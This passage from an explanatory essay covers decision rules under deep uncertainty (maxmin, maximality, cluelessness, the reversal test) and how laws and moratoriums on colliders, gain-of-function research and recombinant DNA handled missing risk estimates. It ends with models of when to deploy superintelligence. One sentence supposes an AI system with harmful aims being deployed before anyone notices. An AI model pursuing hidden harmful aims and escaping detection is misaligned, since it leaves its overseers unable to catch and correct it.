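Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule. One condition is that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain bets must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The theorem shows that a cautious player can choose consistently, but it doesn't show how to get the range from evidence. Officials may use a wide range because they know little or because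 they want to be careful, and no one can tell which from their choices alone.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. Risk avoidance can justify giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when people know the odds. If the paper is right, learning the exact probability of harm would not remove the case for precaution.

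Caution about models can also be a reason to do more. Barnett and colleagues used a related method for a planner who worries that climate and economic models are wrong. The planner invests heavily in clean energy research and immediately cuts emissions, which limits the damage and gives the research more time to succeed. A planner who is more concerned about uncertainty spends even more on research.

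### Testing a plan against many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described what is now called robust decision making, a method for improving the options before choosing among them. Analysts and the people responsible for the decision agree on the goals, the possible plans and the uncertain quantities. The analysts then build a computer model and run a plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those quantities, without saying how likely each combination is.

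The analysts then look for conditions the failures share, often using statistical software. They revise the plan to handle those conditions, run it through the same combinations, and compare each version's cost with the protection it provides. Finally, they can ask how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be for another plan to be better. This is a form of break-even analysis, but the officials now know which probability they need to think about.

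Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency east of Los Angeles, and published the results in 2010. The agency's existing plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. Monitoring conditions and adding measures later reduced the number of high-cost outcomes, and also speeding up groundwater storage and water recycling reduced the number further. The agency could compare these plans without first agreeing on a rainfall forecast.

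The number of high-cost outcomes only counts model runs, so it does not show how likely high costs are. Including more dry futures could have changed this number. Someone who chooses a plan because it succeeds in most runs is therefore close to treating all runs as equally likely, and has to defend how the analysts selected them. Participants also have to judge what counts as a failure and how much they would pay to avoid one.

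The same kind of test applies to the payoff table's assumption that staged deployment loses only 20 if the technology is harmful. With equal probabilities, staged deployment remains the best option if that loss is below 60. Under maxmin expected utility with a probability range from 0.3 to 0.7, the loss must be below about 26. If the harm starts to spread irreversibly in the first stage, the loss could be the full 110. Staged deployment would then be as bad as committing when the technology is harmful, and would bring 50 less when it is safe. Officials who cannot estimate the chance of harm may still be able to find out how quickly they could withdraw the technology, which could determine whether they should start.

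## What if neither option can be ranked above the other?

Suppose the technology would spread from even a small first stage, so that staged deployment offers no protection. The government must then either commit or never commit. If the chance of harm lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, committing is worth between 44 and −44 compared with never committing. Under maxmin expected utility, only the −44 counts, so the government should never commit. Many philosophers see no reason to single out the lowest figure, and conclude that neither option is better than the other.

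A range like this is an imprecise probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a case that seems to call for one, although he rejects imprecise probabilities. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence supports no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and a faster computer would not help find one. It seems more reasonable to hold a range, such as 10% to 80%.

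The usual rule for comparing options under such a range is maximality, which ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. A person may choose any option that no other option ranks above. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) defends the rule as plausible but not certainly correct. Committing is better at 0.3 and never committing is better at 0.7, so the rule permits both.

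### Why this is not a tie

If the chance of harm were exactly 0.5, both options would be worth 0, and any small advantage would make one better. If the developer then offered a fee worth 5 on release, committing would be worth 5, and the government should commit.

With the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the fee changes the value of committing to between 49 and −39, so neither option ranks above the other yet. Either option would need an added advantage of more than 44 to rank higher, so adding 5 to never committing instead would not be enough either. Philosophers call this insensitivity to small improvements, and it shows that the options are not equally good. If they were, anything better than committing would also be better than never committing. Committing with the fee is better than committing without it, but it is not better than never committing.

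*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) makes the same contrast with Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old story that starves between two equally good meals. Most people in its position would pick either meal without hesitating, because they would know that the choice made no difference. An official who tosses a coin between committing and never committing doesn't know that the two outcomes would be equally good.

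Greaves considers three ways to describe the official's position. On the first, an option is permissible unless another beats it at every probability, so both options are permissible, as in an ordinary tie. On the second, an option is wrong if another beats it at even one probability, so both are wrong. The third, which she finds most promising, leaves it indeterminate whether either option is permissible. That would explain why such choices are uncomfortable.

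### Cluelessness about long-run effects

An action's effects continue long after anyone can trace them. Greaves's example is helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when other people travel and meet, and eventually which children they conceive. Those children's lives will probably matter far more than the help did. The effects are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will be about 80 away from zero on average.

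Greaves argues that this "simple" cluelessness is harmless. Helping might lead to a future dictator, but it is equally plausible that not helping would. The unforeseeable effects, however large, therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

"Complex" cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving out bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be better and that it would be worse. These arguments are not mirror images, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse.)

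Mogensen turns this into an argument about which charities to support. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant one critically ill child's wish. The first charity looks far better, but saving lives may also affect the environment, economic growth and the pace of invention, which may in turn affect the risk of human extinction.

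Even a tiny change in that risk could outweigh the lives saved. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If the evidence cannot show whether bednets raise or lower the risk, some reasonable probabilities favour granting wishes. The maximality rule then does not require even a completely impartial donor to prefer the malaria charity.

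The same reasoning can undo a break-even analysis that seemed to settle a choice. With the earlier range of 0.2 to 0.4 for the chance of harm, committing was worth between 22 and 66. Suppose humanity's long-run future is worth 10 million on the same scale, and that committing might raise or lower the chance of losing it by up to 1 in 100,000. That adds between −100 and 100, so committing is now worth between −78 and 166.

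Mogensen's argument assumes that effects in the distant future count at full value and that the range of probabilities is wide enough to include some on both sides. He admits that he cannot prove the range must be that wide and relies on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

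### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

*Brief notes on key limitations* objects that Mogensen himself understates the uncertainty, because he leaves out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. Philosophers call this unawareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson studied how people should reason when they suspect their list of possibilities is incomplete. An analyst can add "something else" to the list and give it a probability of 5%, but she still would not know whether it is good or bad, or which option makes it more likely.

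The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni applied this problem to advanced AI in a series of essays that began in June 2025. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply to him, summarises his example: a pause would give safety research and governments time to catch up, but reckless developers might ignore it, and the others might accumulate work and release it all at once when the pause ends. DiGiovanni concludes that someone who cares impartially about all the consequences has no justified reason to prefer either pausing or continuing.

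If neither option can be ranked above the other, that does not favour continuing, even though continuing requires no new decision. DiGiovanni accepts, however, that an incomplete list is good enough for local goals in familiar settings. A ministry that has to protect hospital patients over the next ten years may therefore be able to rank its options even if someone concerned with the whole future cannot.

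### Ways to recover a ranking

The most direct reply is to settle on a single best guess and maximise expected value. Greaves accepts that this may be correct. This method always gives an answer, but a small change in a guess near 0.5 can reverse that answer. Two officials with the same evidence could therefore make opposite irreversible decisions.

An analyst who represents her doubt by spreading probability over all the values from 0.3 to 0.7 still ends up relying on a single number, because the expected value depends only on the average of the spread. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a person with imprecise beliefs is suspending judgment, which is different from holding an exact number and distrusting it.

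Another reply is to set aside effects that nobody can foresee. Greaves's argument supports this for simple cluelessness, but not where people have specific reasons to expect a large effect and cannot tell whether it would be good or bad. A government could still decide to count only the effects it can estimate, but it would need to defend that as a limit on its responsibilities. It would also have to treat a new chemical the same as one with a century of safe use if their known effects were the same, even though the new one's harms have had much less time to appear.

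*From Cluelessness to Clarity* recommends changing the standard and comparing the worst case of each option. In the AI example, this doesn't rank the options either. Without a pause, someone may deploy a system with harmful aims before anyone notices the problem, and a reckless developer may do the same even with a pause. The essay then suggests asking how far practical measures could improve each worst case. This advice is useful, but the essay concedes that people can compare only the worst cases they have imagined, so unawareness affects this standard too.

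Greaves also doubts that the problem should paralyse anyone. People choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, and governments deciding whether to go to war, face strong reasons on both sides and have no agreed way to weigh them. Most still manage to decide. She suggests that either charity donors should be equally relaxed or something else explains their unease. The comparison shows that people can act without a ranking, though it doesn't help them rank the options.

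### Choosing without a ranking

The maximality rule lets officials choose any option that it does not exclude, and they can decide between these on other grounds, such as a legal duty or the consent of the people at risk. But the rule sometimes excludes too little. Suppose the government could also license the technology in one region, which would bring 20 if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful. At a 0.3 chance of harm, this is worth 5, so it beats never committing. At 0.7 it is worth −15, so it beats committing. The rule therefore permits the regional licence, although at every probability in the range one of the other two options is better.

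A stricter rule would permit only options that are best at some probability in the range, which would exclude the regional licence. Mogensen objects that this rule forbids some of the caution about unknown probabilities that people show in experiments like Ellsberg's.

Officials might instead choose the more reversible option. As in the earlier sections, its advantage depends on whether they will learn something, but here the prospect of learning can make it possible to rank options that could not be ranked before. If the government pauses, is certain to learn whether the technology is safe, and releases it only if it is, pausing is worth 70 when the chance of harm is 0.3, compared with 44 for committing. When the chance of harm is 0.7, pausing is worth 30 and committing is worth −44. Pausing is therefore better than both other options across the whole range.

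If an answer might not arrive, the government could plan to release the technology only after a favourable one. If this plan adds no cost, it beats never committing as long as there is any chance of an answer. It beats committing across the whole range only if that chance is above about 63%. Below that, neither pausing nor committing can be ranked above the other, as before.

### The existing state of affairs

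Many people would settle the choice by leaving things as they are. Psychologists have found that people often favour an option simply because it is the existing one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with more reliable service preferred what they had, and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with less reliable service, 58% preferred what they had and 6% chose the more reliable service.

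Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, we can ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they say both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Few amounts are likely to have that property, so without an explanation there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people oppose a safe way to raise it, but hardly anyone thinks lowering it would help.

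The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that change is good. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs of changing over can justify keeping things as they are. If everybody became four inches taller, people would need new clothes and buildings and gain little in return. One can also object that a change risks a large loss for a small possible gain. The test is less conclusive for very large changes, because it is less surprising for the best value to lie within a wide interval.

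Irreversibility weakens the test further. A person who opposes both a permanent increase and a permanent decrease may want to learn more before losing the ability to choose. That is a good explanation if useful information is likely to arrive. Otherwise, there is still reason to suspect bias.

The existing state may also be unclear. For a technology that firms are improving, it could mean today's level of capability, which a pause would preserve, or the current course of development, which a pause would interrupt. Bostrom and Ord use a similar ambiguity in their double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy can exactly offset the loss. Most people would accept the therapy. The poison later disappears, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would put the poison back, which suggests that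 the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

Bostrom and Ord think that this version already accounts for risk. That is doubtful for an irreversible technology, because people answer the later question after the risk of releasing it has passed. Suppose, using the range from 0.3 to 0.7, that releasing an engineered crop would also prevent a loss of 60 from a plant disease. Release would then be worth between 16 and 104, so the government should release the crop. If the crop has proved safe by the time the disease dies out, the government should be glad to keep it. But without the disease, releasing the untested crop would have been worth between −44 and 44. The double reversal test can therefore show that people would welcome the benefit, but not that the original gamble was worth taking.

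### Permitted steps that end badly

The maximality rule also causes a problem when choices are made in sequence. Suppose the government plans to release the technology with a support programme that adds 5 whatever happens. A new minister decides never to release it, and the programme loses its funding. The next minister decides to release the technology without the programme. The rule permits each change because in each case neither option is better than the other at every probability. But the final plan is 5 worse than the original at every probability.

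Elga makes the same point with two bets on a claim whose probability lies between 10% and 80%. A person knows that she will be offered one bet and then the other, and that she will learn nothing in between.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Range of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

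Each bet could have a positive or negative expected value, so the rule permits her to refuse A and then refuse B. She would then get nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Somebody with an exact probability would always accept at least one of the bets, since A is worth accepting if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

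One remedy is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, it can hardly fix an exact price for every bet. Another remedy is to judge the two decisions as a sequence, and allow only sequences that are best at some probability in the range. But this would forbid a person who had just refused bet A from refusing bet B, while allowing someone offered only B to refuse it, even though B's possible gains and losses are the same for both.

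A person who follows maxmin expected utility can avoid the trap by looking ahead (Mahtani 2016, *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*). If she has accepted A, she will accept B, because accepting it guarantees $5 and refusing it leaves a lowest expected value of −$5. If she has refused A, she will also refuse B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50. She can predict this at the start, so her first choice is between a sure $5 and nothing, and she accepts A.

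Looking ahead does not help someone who follows the maximality rule, because the rule permits either response to B and she cannot predict which she will choose. Mahtani argues that imprecise probabilities make people's betting unstable in general, which threatens every remedy that relies on predicting their later choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, found an acceptable rule that handles Elga's bets, but also constructed a longer puzzle that is harder to solve.

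The simplest remedy is to make a plan at the start and keep to it. Elga objects that rationality alone cannot require people to keep to their plans. Governments have other reasons to keep to theirs, because firms and citizens rely on announced plans and a minister cannot predict what a successor will choose. The government in the example could have compared complete courses of action before its first change of plan. It could then have ruled out release without the support programme, because release with it was better at every probability. It could also have kept funding the programme until it had finally decided against release.

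## What have laws and past moratoriums done with unfinished estimates?

Few laws require officials to follow maximin, maximality or any other formal rule. Most specify who has to supply evidence about a danger, how much is enough, and what is allowed in the meantime. The best-known example is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective environmental protection when serious or irreversible damage threatens.

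Under the principle, a government may not justify keeping a pesticide on sale by pointing out that the studies are unfinished, though it may still argue that a ban would be too expensive or that the damage would be slight. The principle also requires protection to be cost-effective, which is less demanding than a cost-benefit analysis. Officials have to find the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, and they can do that without knowing what the protection is worth.

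Principle 15 does not settle whether to use a technology that is itself meant to prevent environmental damage. Suppose biologists could release rats with a genetic change that would eventually remove all rats from an island and save its seabirds. The release could also cause irreversible damage if the change spread to rats elsewhere, so supporters and opponents could both cite the principle.

Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds states at all. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to settle its status, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it customary law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that it is already a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life, it requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human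 extinction, although scientists disagree about how large that risk is. Such a duty, if it exists, does not determine whether states should pause, license or monitor the technology.

Druzin and colleagues rely partly on general agreement that the risk is above zero, but European courts have asked for more. In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, making related hospital drugs useless. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had banned the antibiotic first. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the EU ban, but the court rejected all its claims in 2002, according to UNEP's summary of the case.

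*Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's rulings, quotes the court as saying that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the danger was real or that its effects would be serious. But they could not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody had checked scientifically. They first had to assess how probable and how serious the harm was. The court also let them depart from their committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality.

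The European Court of Justice took the same approach to genetically modified food in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003). Italy had suspended the sale of foods made from four types of modified maize, although its own health institute saw no danger to consumers on the evidence then available. The court held that a country could suspend sales before a full risk assessment was possible, but only if it had specific evidence of a risk and had made the most complete assessment the circumstances allowed.

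When nobody knows anything about the probability of harm, these rulings can lead to the opposite decision from maximin, because under them such ignorance is not a reason to take a product off the market. But it can keep a product off the market if the product needs approval before sale, like a new medicine or modified crop, because the company must supply the safety evidence before it can sell it.

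### Saying what is missing and going on

American law long let officials proceed without an estimate if they disclosed that it was missing. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, but the act leaves the decision to the agency.

In 1973 a federal appeals court told the Atomic Energy Commission to study the effects of its whole programme for breeder reactors, although commercial reactors were years away. The judges did not accept that such forecasts were just guesswork. They wanted agencies to consider, among other things, whether a programme was already making irreversible commitments.

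In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, issued a regulation on missing information (40 CFR 1502.22). An agency had to disclose any relevant gap. If the missing information was essential to a reasoned choice and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If the agency then went ahead, it had to describe the worst case and say how likely it was.

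The worst-case requirement lasted eight years. In 1983 the Council suggested applying it only above some minimum probability, but withdrew the idea after critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of rare disasters. In 1986 it abolished the requirement, explaining in the Federal Register (1986) that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies had no obvious point at which to end the analysis, because someone can nearly always imagine a worse case.

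From 1986 an agency had to say what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects using generally accepted scientific methods. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) shows that this duty still covered unlikely catastrophes, as long as the evidence for them was credible and not pure conjecture. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that NEPA did not require a worst-case analysis.

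Under this rule, a missing figure could delay a project only while the agency was obtaining it, and only if the cost was bearable. In *The National Environmental Policy Act*, Masinter (2020) argues that agencies still lacked clear guidance on how much study was enough, and proposes using value-of-information analysis to decide. A study's cost would then be "exorbitant" if it exceeded the value of the information.

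In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the Council on Environmental Quality had based its power to issue binding regulations. The Council removed all its NEPA regulations that year, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal final. As a result, no single regulation on missing information now binds every federal agency.

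NEPA still applies, and its 2023 amendments added a narrower provision. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, an agency deciding how thorough a review a project needs has to do new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and time frame are not unreasonable. The old rule mentioned only cost. The amendments also normally give agencies two years to complete a full impact statement, so the deadline can prevent an agency from finishing an estimate that needs a three-year study.

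Otherwise each agency follows its own procedures. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* lists several agencies that replaced regulations with guidance in 2025, and the Department of the Interior (2026) moved much of its procedure into a handbook. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies in these environmental reviews. Opponents of a project will now find it harder to make an agency look for a missing figure.

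### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho tried to use NEPA to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider. They feared that the machine, which CERN was about to start, could destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court ruled that they had not shown a credible threat of harm. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year, ruling that general doubts about the laws of physics were not enough.

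Physicists had already reviewed three possible disasters. Collisions might create "strange matter" that turned ordinary matter into more of itself, a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a bubble of more stable vacuum that spread at the speed of light. Their main argument for safety was that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, many at higher energies, and have not destroyed the Moon. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York State, one group used this argument to put the chance of producing dangerous strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

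Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a number assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. X can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and these two cases do not overlap, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure.

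A more reassuring report would hardly change this. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the report in the example gave a probability that low instead of 1 in a billion, and the reader doubted it just as much, the total would fall by only 0.1%.

Doubts of that size seem reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The strange-matter argument took about 30 steps, so if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Physicists can also be wrong when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons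 and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one type of lithium.

The safety case for the Brookhaven collider had a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived. They corrected the argument and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

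The hardest figure to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues asked how small it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the total probability of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

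One can reply that most errors in a safety argument leave the world as safe as it was. Correcting the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found produced a limit on the risk that was lower than the earlier one. The formula therefore shows that a second figure is missing but does not supply it, and it cannot by itself justify stopping an experiment. Ord and colleagues accept that the formula gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, since holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world.

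They recommend adding independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings offered three arguments about black holes in 2008. First, any black hole from the collider should evaporate at once. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate should keep its electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. Third, if both claims were wrong, black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. These arguments are not fully independent because they share some physics, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

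Legal rules on evidence cannot easily take the second term into account because it includes dangers that current science has missed, and the European rulings and the 1986 American rule exclude dangers without scientific support. Courts also have a practical reason to leave the term out, since an opponent could use it against any experiment.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research on viruses, experts could not agree even on the first term. Virologists give a virus new abilities in these experiments, often to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced altered forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year from January 2012.

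The US government acted after accidents at its own laboratories in 2014. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. Another CDC laboratory sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom in Maryland. That July, a group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that could create pandemic viruses until someone produced a quantitative and credible assessment of the risks and benefits.

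On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially covered 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten. Some of the exempted projects adapted MERS to infect mice so that researchers could test vaccines. Stopping this work would have left people less protected against a disease that was already spreading.

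Published estimates of the risk of an accidental pandemic differed by a factor of at least 3 million. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory worked on such a flu virus. Fouchier replied in 2015 that an accident at his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

Both sides multiplied the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads. Lipsitch and Inglesby used past infections in high-containment laboratories. Fouchier argued that those records were a poor guide to his laboratory's risk because it took extra precautions, such as vaccinating staff. But Ord and colleagues distrust estimates as small as his. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that his argument was wrong and the lower figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby was right, the risk was about 1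 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits, and it delivered a report of about a thousand pages in 2016. Gryphon could estimate how the risk of an experiment compared with that of working on the natural virus. Some changes, such as making a coronavirus more transmissible, could raise the expected harm considerably, while others made little difference. But the firm could not reliably estimate how often accidents would cause a pandemic, because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes and what happens afterward. Its assessment of the benefits was mostly qualitative because nobody could estimate how many lives a given experiment would save.

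These results could not be combined into a cost-benefit analysis. A tenfold increase in risk may be acceptable if the original risk was 1 in a billion, but hardly if it was 1 in 1,000. Governments could obtain the missing error rates by requiring every laboratory to report its accidents for some years, but the three-year pause did not produce such a record. More time would not have made it possible to estimate the benefits of discoveries that nobody had made yet.

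The government's biosecurity advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 without the absolute risk estimate. At the same time, the health department introduced a review of individual projects expected to create dangerous pandemic viruses. A panel would check, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. In its first years the panel reviewed only a handful of projects, partly because funding agencies decided which ones to send.

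The question returned after Covid-19, which some people suspect began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan. A stricter policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the replacement was ready. The 2014 pause had named three groups of viruses, but this one covered any infectious agent or toxin. In July 2025 NIH suspended dozens of projects, many of them on tuberculosis. The 120-day deadline passed in September without a new policy. Like the first pause, this one was to last until officials finished a policy, and nobody had commissioned another estimate of the risk.

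### Containment at Asilomar

Biologists had faced a similar gap four decades earlier. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to move genes between organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

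In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Nobody could say how likely a recombinant bacterium was to cause disease, because most of the organisms they were discussing did not exist yet. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, a critic of the research, later warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life". The participants recommended allowing most experiments, with stricter containment for those suspected to be more dangerous, and postponing a few.

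NIH turned this into guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment used weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The second of its three levels required that no more than 1 in 100 million bacteria be able to keep the new DNA alive in nature. Researchers could partly trade one kind of containment for the other. For example, experiments with primate DNA required either P4 with the second biological level or P3 with the third.

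Researchers could count how many bacteria survived outside the laboratory, although they could not measure the chance of a new epidemic. Assigning experiments to containment levels still depended on judgement. The guidelines generally required more containment for DNA from animals closely related to humans, on the theory that it was more likely to carry something that could infect people, but there was little direct evidence for this ranking.

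Containment also let researchers test the original fear. Researchers at NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* in a maximum-containment laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Specialists at a 1977 meeting had already concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed little special containment.

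Asilomar had drawbacks as a way to decide for everybody, because the organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda and most participants wanted to continue the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, distrusted the result enough to halt the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. A panel of residents without relevant expertise then studied the matter and recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards.

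### How far the cases generalise

In all four American and European examples, officials or scientists replaced the missing estimate with something they could obtain. The environmental rule required a public statement that the estimate was missing. Collider physicists used evidence from the Moon and stars, the health department used reviews of individual projects, and the biologists used barriers they could test. Only the biologists' approach later produced much new evidence about the original danger, which gave NIH a scientific reason to relax the rules.

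The lack of a known disaster after a decision is weak evidence that the decision was wise. Suppose the collider, the recombinant-DNA experiments and the resumed virus research had each carried an independent 20% chance of catastrophe. The chance that none of them caused one would still have been 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The cases are also famous, and others, such as leaded petrol, would suggest different lessons. Public funders could stop much of the virus and recombinant-DNA research by withholding money, which they cannot do with a technology that private firms pay for. The containment measures from Asilomar worked on organisms that laboratories could weaken in advance, but they would be of little use for a gene drive, which has to spread in the wild to work.

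In a 2013 volume for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms. They found only four in which governments had clearly regulated something harmless. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still debating it. Because the review covered only alleged false alarms, it does not show how often precautions in general are unnecessary.

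## How long a delay do models of advanced AI recommend?

Economists and philosophers have calculated how long people should wait before deploying AI much more capable than humans. The best delay ranges from zero to several decades, depending on the model and its inputs.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for a fairly short delay before launching superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people at most kinds of intellectual work. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence with suitable aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

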